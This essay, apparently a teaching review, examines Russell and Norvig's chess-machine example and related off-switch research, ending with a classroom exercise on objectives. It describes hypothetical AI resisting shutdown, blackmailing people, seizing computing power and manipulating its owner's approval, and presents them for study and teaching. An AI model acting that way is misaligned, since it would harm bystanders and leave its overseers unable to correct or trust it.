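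Russell asks on pages 200 to 202 whether a machine that keeps learning will eventually stop deferring altogether, and answers "yes and yes", for two different cases. This is harmless if the machine's initial beliefs give some probability to the person's true preferences, because it then grows more accurate as it grows more certain, and the person never has a reason to switch it off. But if the machine has ruled out the true preferences from the start, it becomes certain of something false. For example, a robot that is sure Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when she values it at 12, will settle on 25. A chess machine whose list of human concerns left out fair play could become just as certain that nobody minds a rustling audience.

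Russell replies that designers should never rule out a logically possible preference. When a person's decisions make no sense to the machine, it should infer that the person cares about something it has not yet considered. Russell admitted in 2019 that, as far as he knew, no working machine of this kind existed.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a machine can be uncertain and still refuse to shut down. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, while a safe alternative is worth 1. A programming error has reversed a sign, so the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It doesn't know θ, but it prefers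 the risky action either way, so a shutdown order gives it no reason to stop.

Carey supposes that the error has a 10% chance of happening and that θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss of 50 then happens 5% of the time, so the average loss is 2.5, which is more than the 2 the person could gain at best. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the machine has the right model of the person.

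In principle, Russell's reply covers this case too, if the machine allows that its own formula may be wrong. Carey answers that no machine can reason about every possible set of values, and that any shortcuts would have to be free of serious errors. Carey prefers a small, separately verified module that shuts the machine down whatever the rest of it calculates. In the example, this module raises the person's expected reward to 0.9, but the benefit disappears if the machine can avoid situations in which the button works. Carey thinks it feasible to describe a machine with no incentive to avoid those situations as an assistance game, so the module could supplement Russell's approach.

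Others have found further gaps. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine might not value learning about people's preferences, or might not be certain to learn the real ones. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) contains a proof that a machine may have a reason to disable its off switch when it and the person have different information, even if the person is perfectly rational. A strong chess machine would often be in that situation, since it could see that it was losing long before its owner did. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions an alternative from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, a machine that has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time and does not need to be uncertain about its objectives.

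Solutions to assistance games are also hard to compute. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks and assumes that the person acts as if alone. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing the person does can stop it from building that shape. If the robot instead assumes that the person is choosing moves to inform it, it can identify the right shape after one move. The method is exact only for a special class of games.

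*AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games to a Minecraft-like building task with about 10^400 possible goals. That is far more than in Russell's example of paperclips and staples, but the designers still had to define the set in advance. A chess machine built the same way would consider fair play only if its designers had included it in the possible goals.

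## How the example is used in teaching

Students who read the textbook in order meet the chess machine before they learn any algorithms. In the Global Edition, the international version of the book, Russell and Norvig finish discussing the machine by page 23. They introduce search algorithms on page 89, and the chapter that explains how chess programs choose their moves begins on page 192.

Penguin's author note for Russell's *Human Compatible* says that over 1,300 universities in 118 countries use Russell and Norvig's textbook. Pearson, its publisher, now says more than 1,500. Both companies sell Russell's books, and a university can be counted as a user even if none of its students read the first chapter.

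### The chapters that return to the problem

Russell and Norvig print the "logical consequence" sentence in italics and mark it with a small triangle in the margin, so even a student who skims the chapter is likely to notice it. They return to the subject at the end of the chapter, where they compare people living alongside superintelligent machines to gorillas, which have almost no control over their future now that humans exist. They also quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning from 1960 that "we had better be quite sure" a machine's purpose is the one we really want. Wiener had started thinking about the long-term future of AI after seeing a checkers program learn to beat the man who wrote it.

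Most of the later chapters keep to the standard model and do not address the problem. Russell and Norvig name chapters 16, 18, 22 and 27 as exceptions. The Global Edition numbers these chapters differently, which matters to a class that uses both versions.

| Chapter | Standard edition | Global Edition | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making Simple Decisions | 16 | 15 | When a machine has a reason to let people switch it off |
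| Multiagent Decision Making | 18 | 17 | Assistance games |
| Reinforcement Learning | 22 | 23 | Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their choices |
| Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI | 27 | 28 | Why choices are a poor guide to preferences, and why people may not have consistent preferences at all |

(Pearson's online contents list leaves out the chapter on computer vision, so the ethics chapter is number 26 there.)

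In the Global Edition, the section on unknown preferences takes up only about four pages and the one on inverse reinforcement learning about three. In the opening chapter, Russell and Norvig overstate a result from one of these sections when they write that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. That is true in the model they analyze later, where a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel room, but not of machines in general, because designers could reward a machine for switching off.

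A student reads in the first few pages that the standard model is inadequate, then spends most of the course learning to use it. The teacher's choice of chapters determines whether the student reaches the alternative.

### What teachers and readers do with the ruses

People treat the passage quite differently in slides and notes from a handful of courses and readers, but these examples are too few to show which treatment is common.

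*Lecture 1*, an undated set of slides for a one-hour class on the textbook's first chapter, changes the chess machine into a "chess agent that hacks the opponent's computer to win". Russell and Norvig don't describe this, though their machine does take extra computing power for itself. One advantage of the new version is that a chess machine has more need to cheat against another computer than against a human. But hacking is already a crime, so students could easily conclude that the machine only needs to be told to obey the law. The slide also doesn't explain that the machine behaves this way because winning is its only objective.

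A reader's summary from September 2021, Alex's Notes' *Russell Norvig Chapter 01*, is closer to the original. In it, a machine might resort to "blackmail or coercion" if winning is its sole objective and it can operate outside the board. The summary also keeps the conclusion that this behavior follows logically from how people defined the goal. It omits bribing the audience, which matters little, and hijacking computing power, which matters more because that example hints that machines with quite different objectives might also seek more resources.

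*Chapter 1 Introduction*, another set of notes, omits both the chess machine and the self-driving car. It keeps the definition of the value alignment problem and the statement that people want machines to pursue "our objectives". A student revising from these notes would learn that the standard model is probably wrong in the long run, but would have no example of why.

Russell doesn't always use the chess machine either. In spring 2021 he and Dawn Song taught *CS 188*, Berkeley's introductory AI course, using the textbook's new fourth edition. In the opening lecture, they describe the danger as AI that is "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want". The text of their slides mentions neither the chess ruses nor the coffee robot. They present the standard model as a special case, which applies when a person can program the objective exactly and correctly. Chess looks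 like the obvious instance of that case, so the textbook's example would have fitted well here.

Other teachers prefer the coffee robot. In *Intelligent Agents*, Möller and Melzer use it in the closing summary of their winter 2025–26 course at the University of Hamburg, and credit Russell's presentations for the off-switch example. They point out that the order to fetch coffee is "very much underspecified", then draw the robot's options as a decision tree. The line about being unable to fetch the coffee if you're dead also appears in UC Davis' *Stuart Russell*, course slides about Russell's ideas, after more ordinary failures such as a chatbot's claim that the largest even number is 9,999,999,998.

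The coffee robot suits a technical course better than the chess machine because it leads directly to a calculation. Russell uses it similarly in conference slides, where he asks how to keep a robot from disabling its off switch and answers that the robot "isn't given an objective!" The chess paragraph covers a wider range of bad behavior, but Russell and Norvig give no mathematics for it.

Some courses still point students to the third edition, which doesn't contain the passage. Niekum (2025), in *CS383*, lists it for an introductory course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst but warns that it is "not a course textbook" and that the lectures won't necessarily follow it. The opening slides define rational behavior as "maximally achieving pre-defined goals." A student who accepts that definition can reach the chess machine example by asking what happens if someone chose the goals badly.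 Niekum works on AI safety and plans to discuss ethics throughout the course, so students may still hear about the problem.

Jamshidi (2026) recommends the fourth edition only as optional reading for *CSCE 580* at the University of South Carolina, with the same warning. Both courses borrow slides from Dan Klein and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley and teach that being rational means maximizing expected utility. Because the book is optional, the shared slides may matter more than its first chapter to many students at such universities.

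### Strengths and weaknesses in class

Anyone who knows that chess players try to win can follow the example without technical knowledge, and the objective looks beyond dispute. Students can blame King Midas's starvation on a greedy man's stupid wish. But asking a chess machine to win is neither greedy nor stupid, and the machine has no malice, so students have to find another explanation for the harm.

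Chess has other attractions for a teacher. Rose-Hulman class slides on Wiener's ideas about a chess-playing machine list the game's cultural importance, its demand for strategy and creativity, and people's long fascination with machines that play it. They also mention that chess evokes warfare. This association could undermine the lesson that a machine can be dangerous without malice, since a student who pictures the machine as a warlord will see it as malicious.

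The example can mislead students in two more serious ways. First, they may think that today's chess engines could do these things. Russell and Norvig do say that the machine must be able to reason and act beyond the board, but a beginner can't tell how far an ordinary engine is from meeting that condition, and in the Global Edition the explanation comes about 170 pages later. Second, students may think that no machine could do anything of the sort, a mistake teachers also have to prevent now that language models work as agents.

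Teachers can also mislead students by suggesting that the designers merely forgot a rule against cheating. A decent player wouldn't use nearly any of the machine's tactics, so "tell it not to cheat" is the natural response. The last tactic, hijacking computing power, best corrects this impression because it harms people who have nothing to do with the game, but it is also the easiest to forget.

No study seems to have tested whether students who read the passage understand the problem better than students who don't, so the arguments for and against the example rest on judgment.

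### A classroom exercise

The following exercise is meant to correct both misunderstandings. Students start from the argument's four premises: the machine can affect the world beyond the board, something in that world would help it win, winning is its only objective, and it picks the action that best serves that objective.

**1. Which premise fails for an ordinary chess engine?**

A Stanford introduction to minimax, the classic algorithm for chess programs, explains how the engine chooses its moves. For each possible move, the engine looks as far ahead as its computing power allows and examines the opponent's possible replies. It then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent answers as strongly as possible. According to Jamshidi's slides, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, all of them arrangements of pieces on a chessboard.

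The rules that the programmers made the engine follow only determine which moves it considers, so they don't give a student a good reason to choose the third premise instead. In University of San Francisco lecture slides, a finished game of chess is worth +1, 0 or −1, and nothing else counts. The engine already has almost exactly the objective that Russell and Norvig warn about, and it is harmless because of the limits on what it can see and do.

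A harder version replaces the engine with a language model that can run programs. The first premise is then at least partly true, and the third becomes the doubtful one, because the models in Malmqvist's experiment nearly always accepted defeat when told only to win.

**2. Write a better objective.**

**3. Swap with a neighbor, and find a ruse that your neighbor's objective still permits.**

The table gives some possible answers to both.

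| Proposed objective | What it stops | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Win using only legal moves | Moving a bishop like a knight | Seating the opponent with the sun in their eyes |
| Win without breaking any rule of chess or of the tournament | Bribing the audience to rustle | Treating the opponent to a heavy lunch and plenty of wine |
| Win, and get a good rating from the opponent afterward | Annoying an opponent who is free to complain | Blackmailing the opponent into giving a good rating as well |
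| Win using only methods the owner has approved | Anything the owner would refuse if asked plainly | Describing the plan so vaguely that the owner agrees |
| Win, with a huge penalty for doing anything except move pieces | Every ruse in the textbook | Pretending to think for an hour, as Pachman did |

The first two ruses appear in the old chess advice about light and dinner that Winter and others have collected, so students can find them without imagining a superintelligence. The third and fourth show that when designers add a person's opinion to the objective, they give the machine a reason to manipulate that opinion.

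The last objective is a good answer, and the teacher should say so. It still allows ordinary gamesmanship, but many players would accept that. The exercise illustrates, but does not prove, Russell and Norvig's claim that nobody can anticipate every way a machine with a fixed objective might misbehave.

The class can then consider a machine that acts in the world. Jamshidi explains rationality with a robot vacuum cleaner that aims to minimize the dust in a room, and presents this as a straightforward case. In *AI Alignment and AI Safety*, Šimánek (2023) asks students at the Czech Technical University in Prague what could go wrong if a superhuman AI had to make sure a room was not so messy. Burning the house down would meet the goal, and killing everyone would keep the room tidy permanently. Šimánek also asks about a child who walks in during the cleaning, and about a precious piano.

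A student who tries to penalize the robot for everything except cleaning has to decide whether it may move a chair, open a window or throw away a piece of paper with writing on it.
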